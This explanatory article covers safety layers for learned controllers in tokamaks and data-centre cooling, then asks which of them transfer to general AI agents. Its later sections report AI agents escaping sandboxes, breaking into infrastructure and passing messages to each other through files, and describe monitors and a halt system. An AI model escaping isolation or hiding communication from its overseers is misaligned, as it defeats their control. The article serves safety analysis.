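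The team could also leave DIII-D's own vertical stabiliser running. This conventional loop acts 20,000 times a second, five times as often as the network. The team kept it on throughout the first test, then switched it off partway through the next discharge, and the network held the plasma just as well until the end. This order was sensible because the stabiliser provided a backup until there was some evidence that the network could control the plasma without it.

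The same discharge had more heating than the plasma the team had based the training on. The network kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Its reward had scored the plasma's shape, centre and X-point, with no separate term for the distance to the wall. For a second session, the team trained controllers differently, and these kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres of its target and handled changes in heating better.

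For future power plants, Subbotin and colleagues suggest defining normal operation as the range of plasmas used in training. Anything outside that range would count as a failure and trigger machine protection. This rule is clear and wouldn't rely on the network to detect its own mistakes. But the network can't measure some of the conditions they varied in training, such as temperature and impurities, so the trigger would need other real-time instruments. The rule would also stop some discharges that were going fairly well. One of their controllers, trained on a plasma with little heating, kept control of a strongly heated one, though with larger errors.

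#### Two ways to divide the work on EXL-50U

Vertical control is a pressing problem on EXL-50U. Xing and colleagues report that 95 of 251 discharges (38 per cent) in one earlier series disrupted, and that loss of vertical control accounted for 77 per cent of the identified causes.

Guo and colleagues used the conventional PID loop for that problem because their network was too slow. The network adjusted the other coils once a millisecond to control the plasma's current and position. Operators chose before each discharge whether to use it, and a 10-millisecond transition smoothed the handover. In the longest run, the network controlled the plasma's current and position for 650 milliseconds. Compared with a similar discharge under PID control, the average radial error fell from 1.6 to 0.5 centimetres, but the largest error in plasma current rose from 19 to 32 kiloamperes.

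The vertical loop was separate from the network, but the network's actions still affected it. The network relied heavily on one pair of coils and reduced the current in another pair that normally does much of the vertical positioning. Guo and colleagues warn that this could leave less margin for vertical stability in more demanding plasmas. The conventional loop would then have to stabilise a plasma that the network had made harder to control. They also say that the policy has no hard safety guarantees and that the machine needs a fallback PID controller and an interlock.

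Xing and colleagues gave their network control of only the fast vertical coils. It took the plasma's vertical position as input and output one voltage, which the software kept between −180 and +180 volts. The network controlled the coils only during a preset window, after which the standard controller took over again.

In simulations of a plasma it had not trained on, the basic policy followed a moving target less accurately than PID but used less voltage. Adding a correction for accumulated error made the policy more accurate than PID.

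On the real machine, the network controlled the plasma in more than ten discharges without losing it during the learned-control window. In seven of them, the team compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the 100 milliseconds of learned control that followed. Both usually kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres, and the network used less voltage every time. These results are good evidence that the controller works in steady conditions, but weaker evidence about rare failures. A controller that failed in one window out of ten would still have about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten without a failure.

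One discharge also showed the network's control weakening. The network ran for 200 milliseconds, and the plasma stayed steady for the first half. Then the plasma current began to ramp down, and the vertical oscillations grew. The plasma moved considerably more after the 200 milliseconds ended and standard control resumed. Xing and colleagues don't count that movement against the network, because the network was no longer in control. But a fallback controller has to start with the plasma in whatever state it is in at the handover, so a fair test of the handover would include what happens just afterwards. If the end time is preset, the handover may also come when the plasma is hardest to control.

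### Plans for ITER-scale machines and SPARC

Learned control of reactor-scale plasmas has so far been done only in simulation. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy for an ITER-scale plasma in TORAX, an open-source simulator from Google DeepMind. Every half-second, the policy sets three targets, which faster controllers would carry out on a real machine. Each target has a fixed range and a maximum change per step.

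| Target | Allowed range | Largest change per half-second |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma current | 10 to 16 MA | 0.05 MA |
| Beam power | 0 to 100 MW | 5 MW |
| Elongation | 1.65 to 2.00 | 0.01 |

Changing the plasma current by 1 megaampere takes at least ten seconds, which would give other systems, and perhaps an operator, time to intervene. The simulation leaves out the faster controllers and the equipment's physical delays, so it can't show whether the plasma would survive the changes the policy commands.

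Choi and colleagues also tested whether the policy responded to its measurements by adding a constant error to the stored-energy reading. It responded, as a feedback controller should. But a controller that corrects a false reading pushes the true value off target, as with BCOOLER's supply-pipe thermometer. If the instrument reads 20 megajoules too low, the plasma ends up with about 20 megajoules too much.

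Google DeepMind announced its partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems in October 2025. The work they described then was also in simulation, using TORAX to look for good ways to run SPARC. The tokamak is still under construction in Massachusetts, so no learned controller has been tested on a real SPARC plasma. The company has been aiming for a first plasma in 2027. SPARC's designers have proposed one protection that would not depend on any controller. When the plasma current collapses, it would induce a current in a specially shaped coil, whose magnetic field would scatter the fast electrons before they could build up into a damaging beam.

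## What could these safety layers guarantee, and what did they leave out?

The limits that Lazic and colleagues set for cooling a Google server floor guaranteed that no fan would run below its minimum speed, but they didn't guarantee that the aisles would stay cool enough. Most safeguards on learned controllers similarly restrict the commands without guaranteeing the results. Control engineers have methods that can guarantee results, but these require more knowledge of the system being controlled than most of these projects had.

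### Legal commands and an overheated room

Clamping forces a command into its range. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a clamp makes any controller's commands admissible, meaning that they respect the equipment's limits. This guarantee holds however badly the controller was trained, provided that the clamp runs and no command can bypass it.

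A small model of a server room shows how little this says about temperature. (The numbers are invented.) Every five minutes the servers add 2 degrees to the room and the cooling removes up to 3:

T[next] = T + 2 − 3u

Here u is the cooling command, as a percentage of full power. It must stay between 20 and 100 per cent and may change by at most 20 percentage points per step, to protect the machinery. The room must not exceed 27°C. It starts at 22°C with the cooling at 20 per cent, and a controller that only minimises energy use keeps the cooling at that level.

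| Step | Command | Is the command legal? | Temperature afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Yes | 23.4°C |
| 2 | 20% | Yes | 24.8°C |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | 26.2°C |
| 4 | 20% | Yes | 27.6°C |

After the third step the room is still below its limit, but the controller can no longer keep it there. Even if the controller now raises the cooling as fast as it is allowed to, the temperature goes to 27.0 and then 27.2 before it falls, because the rate limit that protects the machinery makes the recovery too slow.

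A tighter clamp could fix this. With a minimum of about 67 per cent, the room would never warm up. But the cooling would run at that level even when the servers were idle, which would eliminate most of the energy savings. A clamp can guarantee the outcome only if every command it permits is safe in the worst conditions.

### Safe sets

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, so it breaks no limit, but the driver can no longer avoid the crash. A useful definition of safety has to count such states as unsafe.

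A set S of plant states is a safe set if, for every state x in S,

x is within the plant's limits, and

some permitted command u makes the next state, f(x, u), also lie in S.

The function f describes how the plant responds. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) calls the second condition control invariance. Because this condition applies again at each following state, a plant that starts in S can stay within its limits indefinitely. The condition guarantees only that a safe command exists, so something still has to make sure the controller uses one.

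In the server room, a state consists of the temperature and the last cooling command, since the last command determines how quickly the cooling can increase. After a command of 20 per cent, the fastest recovery is to command 40, 60 and then 80 per cent. These commands change the temperature by +0.8, +0.2 and −0.4 degrees, so the room warms by 1.0 degree before it starts to cool. The highest safe temperature after a 20 per cent command is therefore 26.0 degrees.

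| Last cooling command | Highest safe temperature |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26.0°C |
| 40% | 26.8°C |
| 60% or more | 27.0°C |

The same reasoning gives a rough safe set for an unstable plasma. If the plasma is a distance z from its place, the instability grows at a rate γ, and the coils can push it back at a speed of at most V, then

dz/dt = γz − v, with v between −V and V

Once γ|z| exceeds V, no command can bring the plasma back, so the safe set is the region where |z| is at most V/γ. Suppose V, the fastest the coils can move the plasma, is 14 metres per second (an invented figure). TCV's most elongated plasma had a growth rate of 1,400 per second, so the coils could recover it from a displacement of up to 1 centimetre. In the first TCV demonstration the rate was 150 per second, which raises the limit to about 9 centimetres. Delays in the power supplies would reduce both limits.

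The safe set is hard to compute for real plants. The exact method divides the range of every variable into a grid and calculates backwards from the forbidden states. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the method's practical limit at about six continuous variables. With ten grid points per variable, six variables give a million states, while the 50 sensor values that BCOOLER used would give 10⁵⁰.

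### A filter that keeps an escape route

Engineers can avoid mapping the whole safe set by checking, at each step, that the plant can still get from where it is to somewhere known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, built the predictive safety filter on this idea. The learned controller proposes a command, u_L, and the filter looks for a sequence of commands u₀, u₁, … that solves

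minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖

subject to: the model predicts that every state and command for the next N steps will be within limits, and that the last state will lie in a terminal safe set

The terminal safe set is a small region where a simple controller is known to keep the plant safe from then on. The filter sends the first action of its plan, u₀, to the plant and keeps the rest as a backup, then solves the problem again with new measurements. If the plant could still reach the terminal set safely after the learned controller's proposed action, u_L, the filter sends that action unchanged (u₀ = u_L).

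In the server room, the terminal set can be any temperature up to 27.0 degrees with cooling at 60 per cent or more, because the controller can always go to 80 per cent next and cool the room. At 24.8 degrees, the learned controller proposes 20 per cent again. That would take the room to 26.2 degrees, too warm for any escape route to keep it within 27.0, so the filter raises the command to about 22.2 per cent. The escape route then continues with 42.2 and 62.2 per cent, and the temperature rises to 26.1, 26.9 and 27.0 degrees before it falls. At the next step, the filter has no margin left and has to follow that route exactly.

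When the filter can't find a new plan, it follows the rest of the last good one, which still leads to the terminal set. Once the system reaches that set, the filter uses the simple controller. The filter therefore never depends on the learned controller producing a sensible command.

The proof depends on the model. If the servers actually add 2.2 degrees per step, the command of 22.2 per cent takes the room to 26.3, and the temperature then peaks at about 27.6 even with the fastest possible recovery. An error of 0.2 degrees per step breaks the guarantee because the filter made the smallest change it could and left no margin. Engineers can plan for such errors by tightening the limits. If they allow for 0.2 degrees of extra heat per step, the highest safe temperature after a 20 per cent command falls from 26.0 to 25.6. The guarantee then holds for any error up to 0.2 degrees per step, but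 it requires more cooling. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge that small departures from the model can make such a filter fail, and they add a recovery procedure that steers the plant back towards states where the filter works.

Another design slows the plant's approach to the boundary. It uses a barrier function, b(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and requires

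b(next state) ≥ b(present state) − α(b(present state))

The function α sets how much of the remaining margin one step may use. At 24.8 degrees after a 20 per cent command, the room is 1.2 degrees inside its safe set. If a step may use half of that margin, the filter sends a 30 per cent command instead of 22.2 per cent. Schoellig and colleagues note that this check takes little computation during operation, but finding a valid b is generally difficult for nonlinear systems.

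Researchers have tried learning the filter as well, which brings back the problem of errors in learned predictions. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the filter's threshold according to how wrong its recent predictions were. In their simulations, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, but they describe the guarantee as soft.

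All these filters are easier to build when the plant has a simple safe state. The simulated car in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* had a valid filter because a stopped car is safe. In most server rooms, full cooling is a safe state as long as the cooling works. An elongated plasma has no such simple state, because switching off the coils loses the plasma.

### Switching before it is too late

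The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, replaces the controller instead of correcting its commands. It has three parts: a complex controller that engineers can't verify, a simple controller that they can, and a decision module that chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits from there. These states form a safe set, though usually not the largest one, because another controller might be able to recover from more states.

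The decision module has to switch while the plant is still recoverable. A common rule sets the switching threshold inside the edge of the recoverable region, by the furthest the plant can travel in one step. In the server room, the simple controller raises the cooling by 20 points a step until the room cools. The edge is at 26.0 degrees after a 20 per cent command, and the room can warm by at most 1.4 degrees in a step, so the module switches above 24.6. At 24.8 it hands control from the learned controller to the simple one, and the room peaks at 25.8. This uses more energy than the predictive filter, which let the room reach 27.0, but it would also have kept the room within its limit despite the extra 0.2 degrees of heat.

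Hobbs and colleagues describe a system of broadly this kind in operational use, where the complex controller is a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called three times for the student to recover. The aircraft's collision-avoidance software then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The software required a manoeuvre that would work and a good estimate of the last moment to begin it, but it didn't have to identify the cause of the dive.

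Both requirements are hard to meet. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a switching rule can be no better than the engineers' knowledge of where the backup controller can recover. The decision module and the backup also have to run on every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if they share an operating system with the learned controller and that operating system crashes.

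### What the deployed systems had

None of the published deployments had a computed safe set, a predictive safety filter with a terminal set, or a backup controller with a proven region of recovery, though several had something similar to one of these.

| Safeguard | What it can prove | Closest published example |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties during training | Nothing about the live plant | TCV's magnet controller |
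| Clamp | Every command is within its range | Google's server floor, BCOOLER |
| Forecast of each command's effect | Readings stay within limits for the forecast period, if the forecast is right | BCOOLER |
| Predictive safety filter | The plant stays within its limits, if the model's error is bounded | None; BCOOLER is nearest |
| Simplex switch | The plant stays within its limits, if the backup works from the switching point | None; the failovers of Google and BCOOLER are nearest |
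| Operator override | A person can stop the controller | Google, BCOOLER |

BCOOLER's filter forecast 15 minutes ahead but did not require that a safe option remain afterwards. In the server room, a filter that looked only one step ahead would make the same mistake. It would allow the 20 per cent command at 24.8 degrees, because 26.2 is under the limit, but after that no command could prevent a violation. For most days, the missing requirement might have been fairly easy to add. Luo and colleagues had a conventional controller whose ordinary settings were known to work, and the filter could have required that the plant could still return to them in time. A bound on the forecast error would be harder to supply, since the disagreement between BCOOLER's networks did not provide one.

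Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, identify a further weakness in filters that test commands one at a time. If each test wrongly passes an unsafe command with probability α, and the controller may keep proposing until one passes, the chance that an unsafe command gets through k independent tests is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α at 5 per cent, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe proposal is 40 per cent after ten such proposals and 92 per cent after 50. Wan and colleagues do not discuss BCOOLER, but the same concern applies to its search through 100,000 candidates. The formula would overstate the risk there, because the networks' errors on similar commands are related and many of the candidates are safe.

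Wan and colleagues certify the whole set of permitted commands at once. Suppose the thermometer in the server room may be wrong by up to half a degree. The filter can add half a degree to the reading and permit only commands that are safe at that temperature. If the model is right, the filter fails only when the thermometer's error exceeds half a degree, and the chance of that is the same whether the controller searches through ten commands or 100,000. They prove that this kind of guarantee holds for any controller, even one built to defeat the filter, if a verified fallback exists and every command must pass through the filter.

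The risks also add up over time. By the same paper's bound, a risk of about one in 29,000 per command is enough to keep the chance of a violation below 1 per cent over a day of 288 commands. For one second of plasma control at TCV's rate, the figure is one in a million. Higher risks per command might also meet the 1 per cent target, but nobody has published error rates for a deployed filter to compare with these figures.

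No safety filter, however good its algorithm, can make up for a missing measurement. BCOOLER's readings looked the same whichever of its two thermometers was wrong, but a setpoint of 47°F was safe in only one of those cases. Wan and colleagues prove that when two such cases look identical, a filter that permits a command 90 per cent of the time when it is safe must also permit it at least 90 per cent of the time when it is unsafe. A third thermometer can solve this problem by showing which of the other two is wrong.

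Gamble and Gao say that Google's automatic failover acted after the system had violated a constraint, and BCOOLER's automatic exit did the same. This matches a Simplex switch only if the constraint is set early enough. In the server room, an alarm at 24.6 degrees matches the Simplex rule, but one at 27 is too late. Google's deliberately narrow operating range may have left room for an early alarm. Neither project published the distance between its alarm limits and the point of harm, or a calculation of how far the plant could overshoot.

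TCV's controller had the weakest safety guarantees. According to Schoellig and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a model of the plant doesn't guarantee safety by itself, even with penalties in the reward. Degrave and colleagues leave analysis of their controller's robustness to future work, and cite research on predictive safety certification among the possible methods. A predictive safety filter would be difficult to run in the 50 microseconds available, although later tests of current limits on TCV suggest that solving small optimisation problems is feasible on that machine.

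Research on cooling has gone further than deployed systems have. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* reports that correcting the commands a controller had chosen prevented far more overheating than shaping its reward did. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a safety layer that uses the laws of heat flow to correct commands while the controller is learning, which reduces violations but does not eliminate them.

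Another approach is to prove that the trained policy is safe without a filter. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) calculated how much their network's output could change when its inputs changed, and used this to show that the policy would keep rooms within their temperature limits by a margin of about 2 degrees. This approach suits a controller with fixed weights, like TCV's, but BCOOLER was retrained every day and would have needed a new proof each time.

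Training a controller with its safety filter running also works better than adding the filter afterwards. In an example by Schoellig and colleagues, a program learned to balance a pole on a cart faster when a filter kept the cart within bounds. The same approach might have helped Seo and colleagues' controller on DIII-D, which was first subject to the minimum beam power limit on the real machine.

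### What the designs left out

The omissions are of three kinds, and the entries in each column below are separate lists.

| Authority withheld from the controller | Hazards the published designs don't address | Evidence not published |
|---|---|---|
| Changing its own limits | Forged sensor data | Incidents at the cooling sites |
| Changing its goal | An attack on the cloud link | Near misses |
| Scheduling slow equipment | Interaction with other automated systems | Tests of failover under fault conditions |
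| Starting the plasma | Gradual wear, except for a few rules | Audits by outsiders |
| | A controller that works against its limits | |

#### Authority withheld

The builders chose everything in the left-hand column, though not always for safety. Gamble and Gao say that operators kept control of the operating boundaries. In BCOOLER, people wrote the limits and the objective into a configuration file, and daily retraining changed only the networks' predictions. This separation is important because a program that could edit its limits could save energy by relaxing them.

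Chiller rotation and plasma start-up were left out mostly because of limits on what the controllers could learn. BCOOLER's networks predicted only minutes ahead, and TCV's simulated runs began with a plasma already formed. Better models might remove the reason for these exclusions, and the operators would then have to decide whether to keep them.

#### Hazards without a published answer

When a publication doesn't mention a safeguard, that is weaker evidence of its absence than a statement that it was left out. Google almost certainly protected the connection to its data centres, and companies have good reasons not to describe such defences. Readers can still check the published safety mechanisms against each hazard.

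Forged sensor readings would defeat most of these safety layers at once, because the forecasts, the check for violations and the operators' screens all rely on the plant's sensors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter fed the same corrupted data as the controller can fail at the same moment. Old data can do similar harm. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh estimates of the plant's state among a filter's requirements. BCOOLER filled short gaps in a sensor's record with earlier readings, which is sensible for a brief fault, but someone who could block a sensor's messages could hide a rising temperature until the permitted gap ran out. A few independent thermometers wired directly to an interlock would be a cheap defence.

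If an attacker sent commands over the cloud link, Google's local check would reject any outside their allowed ranges. But a series of allowed commands can still cause overheating, as the server room example shows, and the local monitoring would then have to detect it. *S3A* (2012) extends Simplex to cover attacks by putting the decision module on a separate chip, where it monitors the plant and also checks the controlling computer for signs of malware.

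Other automated systems can change the safe set without changing the cooling. If a program that distributes computing work raises the servers' heat from 2.0 to 2.5 degrees per step, the highest safe temperature after a 20 per cent command drops from 26.0 to 24.9. A room at 25.5 degrees then becomes unsafe even though its cooling controller worked correctly. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) discusses a rover that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Its safety controller relies on the rover's other components behaving in certain ways, but those components' advanced controllers may not guarantee that behaviour. The cooling accounts treat the servers' load much like the weather, as something the controller can measure but not influence.

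The designers considered wear. Besides the caps on sudden changes and on restarting chillers, Luo and colleagues mention a requirement to share running time among the chillers. These rules limit particular kinds of wear, but a controller that acts every five minutes can still move a valve 105,000 times a year with every movement inside its limits. A reward that counts only energy does not discourage this. To limit the total number of movements, the software would have to count them and treat the count as part of the plant's state.

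The last hazard is a controller that searches out gaps in its limits. BCOOLER did this to a small extent when it used up the margin between the two thermometers while optimising only for energy savings. None of the accounts reports a deliberate attempt to get harmful commands past the safety layer. An ordinary search program could run such a test by looking for permitted sequences of commands that overheat a simulated plant.

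#### Evidence that nobody published

The tokamak teams have been fairly open about failures, and several of their papers describe disruptions. The cooling teams have published less about theirs. Luo and colleagues mention that the plant sometimes stopped using BCOOLER, but do not say how often. Reports of near misses, such as a temperature that came within a fraction of a degree of its limit, would be more informative than reports of violations alone, because near misses should be much more common.

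*Towards Safe World Models* recommends that developers report a safety layer's delays, false alarms, margins and success at recovering, as well as the system's task performance. The published figures for the cooling deployments mostly cover task performance. No account mentions an outside audit. Trane's staff could stop the controller in the BCOOLER trial, which is a real check, but they were partners in the trial and co-authors of the BCOOLER paper.

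BCOOLER's trials partly tested handing back control. Because control switched daily, the old controller must have taken over about 40 times at each site. If all 40 handovers went well, a failure rate above about 7 per cent would be unlikely. But these handovers were planned and the plant was in good order, so they didn't test an emergency handover, when something is already wrong. Testing that would mean creating a fault on purpose, for example by cutting the cloud connection on a hot afternoon.

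*LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulated liquid-cooling plant for training controllers, sets out a plan to collect evidence in stages. The controller would move from simulation to a small physical test rig, and then to a real data centre in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but its commands are only logged. After that it would run a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode would show how often the safety layer rejects a command, and the logged commands couldn't do any harm. It can't show how the plant would have responded, so the failover would still need a test on real equipment.

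## Which safeguards still work for more general agents?

BCOOLER could change 12 settings on a chiller plant, and TCV's controller could change 19 voltages. A general agent is a program that writes its own commands, uses many software tools and plans over hours or days. Most general agents choose their actions with a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. If a data-centre owner asked a general agent to cut the cooling bill, it could raise a water temperature, but also rewrite the control program, move computing jobs to another building or cancel a maintenance visit.

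The safeguards on learned controllers would work on such an agent, for the same reasons as before, if five premises held:

1. People can list the possible actions in advance.
2. Harm shows in a few measurements.
3. A safe fallback exists.
4. There is time to intervene, or failure is cheap.
5. The agent can neither change its limits nor reason about its overseers.

Different safeguards depend on different premises, so an agent that breaks one premise doesn't defeat all of them.

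| Premise | Safeguards that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Listable actions | Clamps, action constraints, the local check on commands |
| Measurable harm | Filters that forecast readings, monitoring for violations |
| Safe fallback | Automatic failover, handing back control |
| Time to intervene, or cheap failure | Operator override, trials on real equipment |
| No influence over limits or overseers | All of the above |

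### Can people list the possible actions?

Engineers could describe every permitted command in cooling and plasma control. For BCOOLER, this took only a range for each setting and some rules about how settings combine. Because settings such as temperature are ordered, an engineer who knows that 44 and 46 degrees are both safe can also be fairly confident about 45.

Text commands have no such order. Changing one word can turn a command that lists files into one that deletes them, and the effect of running a program depends on what the program contains. An agent that can only press buttons on a fixed menu still satisfies the premise, but an agent with a command line does not.

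Engineers can still write rules for the commands that worry them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small programming language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is an attempt to transfer money, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the task, take a preset substitute action, or ask the language model to reconsider. The last option is probably the weakest, because it relies on the same model that proposed the action.

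The rules run as ordinary code between the model's decision and the action, much like the local check in Google's data centres. On a chiller plant, a rule could block any command that sets the water above 45°F, which would be an action constraint.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, first with rules they wrote by hand and then with rules written by o1, an OpenAI language model.

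| Agent | Test cases | Stopped by hand-written rules | Stopped by o1's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 750 risky instructions | Over 90% | 87% |
| Household robot | 250 hazardous tasks | All | 71% or 96% (see below) |
| Self-driving car | 8 law-breaking scenarios | All 8 | 5 of 8 |

The code agent refused or failed to act on many of the risky instructions. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the hand-written rules flagged 333 of them. Another 58 did not contain the fault the instruction had asked for. Without those 58, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 per cent. Human reviewers let about one in six of the flagged programs run because they were harmless.

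These results are good for known hazards, but they provide little evidence about hazards nobody has described, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests covered. The rules that o1 wrote are better evidence, because the model saw only a tenth of the code and robot cases and the researchers tested its rules on the rest. Some of its rules against deleting critical files covered only the files and folders in its examples and missed similar ones. BCOOLER's engineers had the same difficulty with limits that nobody had thought to write down.

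The robot figures for o1 are harder to interpret because the paper describes one of them inconsistently. It gives a precision of 95.56 per cent, which normally means the share of interventions that were justified, and a recall of 70.96 per cent, the share of hazards caught. Elsewhere, however, it describes the 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases stopped. If the usual definitions apply, o1's rules missed almost three hazards in ten.

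One of the hand-written robot rules handles a long list of possible actions better, by letting the robot pour liquid only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This rule prevented 96 hazardous tasks without anyone having to list laptops, sockets and everything else that water can ruin. If the list leaves out a harmless object, the robot refuses a harmless job, whereas a list of forbidden objects allows anything its writers forget. The ranges on cooling setpoints also list what is permitted, and this is probably the most useful feature for designers of general agents to copy.

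Such lists make the robot somewhat less useful. With the hand-written rules, it completed 54.26 per cent of the safe tasks, down from 58.62 per cent, a loss of about one in 13 of the tasks it could previously do. The rule that o1 wrote for the same hazard banned all pouring, which would also have stopped the robot from watering the plants.

Speed is not a serious obstacle for more general agents. Checking the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs averaged 25 seconds. The same check would take 28 control cycles on the TCV tokamak.

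### Does harm show in a few measurements?

Sensors could mostly detect unsafe conditions in cooling, where a thermometer shows overheating, although BCOOLER's two thermometers gave conflicting readings on whether a 47-degree setpoint was safe. On the TCV tokamak, instruments measure the coil currents directly, and the loss of a plasma is obvious within milliseconds.

An agent that runs servers can do harm that no gauge records. Deleting a backup has no effect until somebody needs it, and a wrong line in a configuration file may have none until the next restart, perhaps months later. Temperature, load and error rates are still worth watching, but they cover only part of what can go wrong.

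An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that a visible fault can be the smaller part of the problem. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the company's account. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had access to an internal service that stores software components for other programs to download. They reached the internet through this service and also wrote files to it to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

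On 4 July the service became unstable and stopped working. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The report doesn't say outright that the agents caused the failure, but the order of events suggests it. Someone monitoring only whether the service was running would have seen a fairly ordinary outage and could easily have missed the break-in.

The incident also shows the limits of checking actions one at a time. Writing a file to a storage service is normally harmless, but in this case the purpose of the files was the problem. OpenAI has since written that monitoring individual actions is not enough for models that work alone for hours, days or weeks. A server room presents a simpler version of this problem. Engineers can calculate a safe set for it because they can describe its condition with a temperature and the last cooling command. Nobody knows how to calculate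 a safe set for an agent with broad access, because the condition of the system includes every file the agent can change and every message it has sent.

OpenAI uses other models to monitor its agents. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, these models examine the reasoning and actions of a model in training, and raise an alarm or pause the job, depending on the risk. This can catch harm that no instrument measures, but a model's judgement is less reliable than a reading from a good thermometer.

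The number of actions also makes general agents harder to monitor. In an invented example, a group of agents takes 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The monitor raises about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine are real. With BCOOLER's 288 commands a day, the same rate of false alarms would produce about three, which one person could easily check. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, advises operators to compare false alarms with real faults in this way. It warns that false alarms distract staff and can lead to further mistakes.

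### Is there a safe fallback?

Data-centre cooling systems could fall back on their old control rules. Plasma control had only a partial fallback, because a conventional controller could hold a simple plasma but not necessarily one in a snowflake configuration.

Stopping a general agent is the obvious fallback, and it works fairly well in research. OpenAI has done this several times in 2026. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. After another escape on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Such pauses delay research, but no plant or customer service depends on a model still in training.

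An agent that runs servers is harder to stop safely than one that controls cooling, because stopping it doesn't finish or undo the work it has begun. Suppose an agent is changing the network settings on 100 servers and someone stops it after 60. Those 60 may no longer be able to communicate with the other 40, and letting the agent finish might have been safest. Cooling rarely has this problem, because the old controller can send its usual setpoints and the temperatures will gradually return to normal.

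Backups can restore files and settings, so they partly replace the missing fallback. CISA recommends keeping a known good state that staff can restore, and updating existing safety procedures and incident plans to cover the ways an AI system can fail. But restoring a backup can't unsend an email, and restoring last night's copy of a database loses today's orders.

A general agent may also have a less reliable fallback. BCOOLER replaced a program that stayed installed and could run the plant again at any time. A general agent often takes over work that people used to do, so those people are the fallback. According to CISA, staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Their ability to take over may therefore decline the longer the agent works well, unless they regularly run the system without it.

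### Is there time to intervene, or is failure cheap?

Either half of this premise is enough. Air-cooled plants met the first half, and TCV met the second because it can survive a disruption. A large tokamak such as ITER would meet neither.

Which safeguards still work for an agent running servers depends on the action. Operators have minutes to respond to a badly chosen cooling setpoint in an air-cooled room, but deleting a database may take a second and be irreversible. Even for plant control, the CISA guidance advises owners to limit active control by AI without a person involved, and warns that problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them".

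The human override at Google's data centres depended on that time. The closest published equivalent for general agents is Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs at OpenAI, described in the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Each time a research job requests more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the software refuses the job's next request. All these jobs use the same software, so the check works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the maximum delay as 35 seconds after the decision to intervene. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of getting a new one for every request.

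| | Override at Google's data centres (2018) | Control Room (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | The learned controller's authority over a cooling plant | Model output in research jobs |
| Who or what can use it | Operators | Staff and monitoring software |
| Delay after the decision | Not published | Up to 35 seconds |
| What runs afterwards | Conventional cooling rules | Nothing, until staff restart the job |
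| If the stopping system itself fails | Not published | The software refuses all the requests it covers |

The last row describes what engineers call failing closed. This suits research, but a cooling plant would also need a fallback controller, because the servers still need cooling after the agent stops. 凤凰网 reports that the refusal mechanism covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and that the models it offers to the public have separate shutdown arrangements. Control Room's record therefore won't show how well a halt system works for an agent that customers or equipment depend on.

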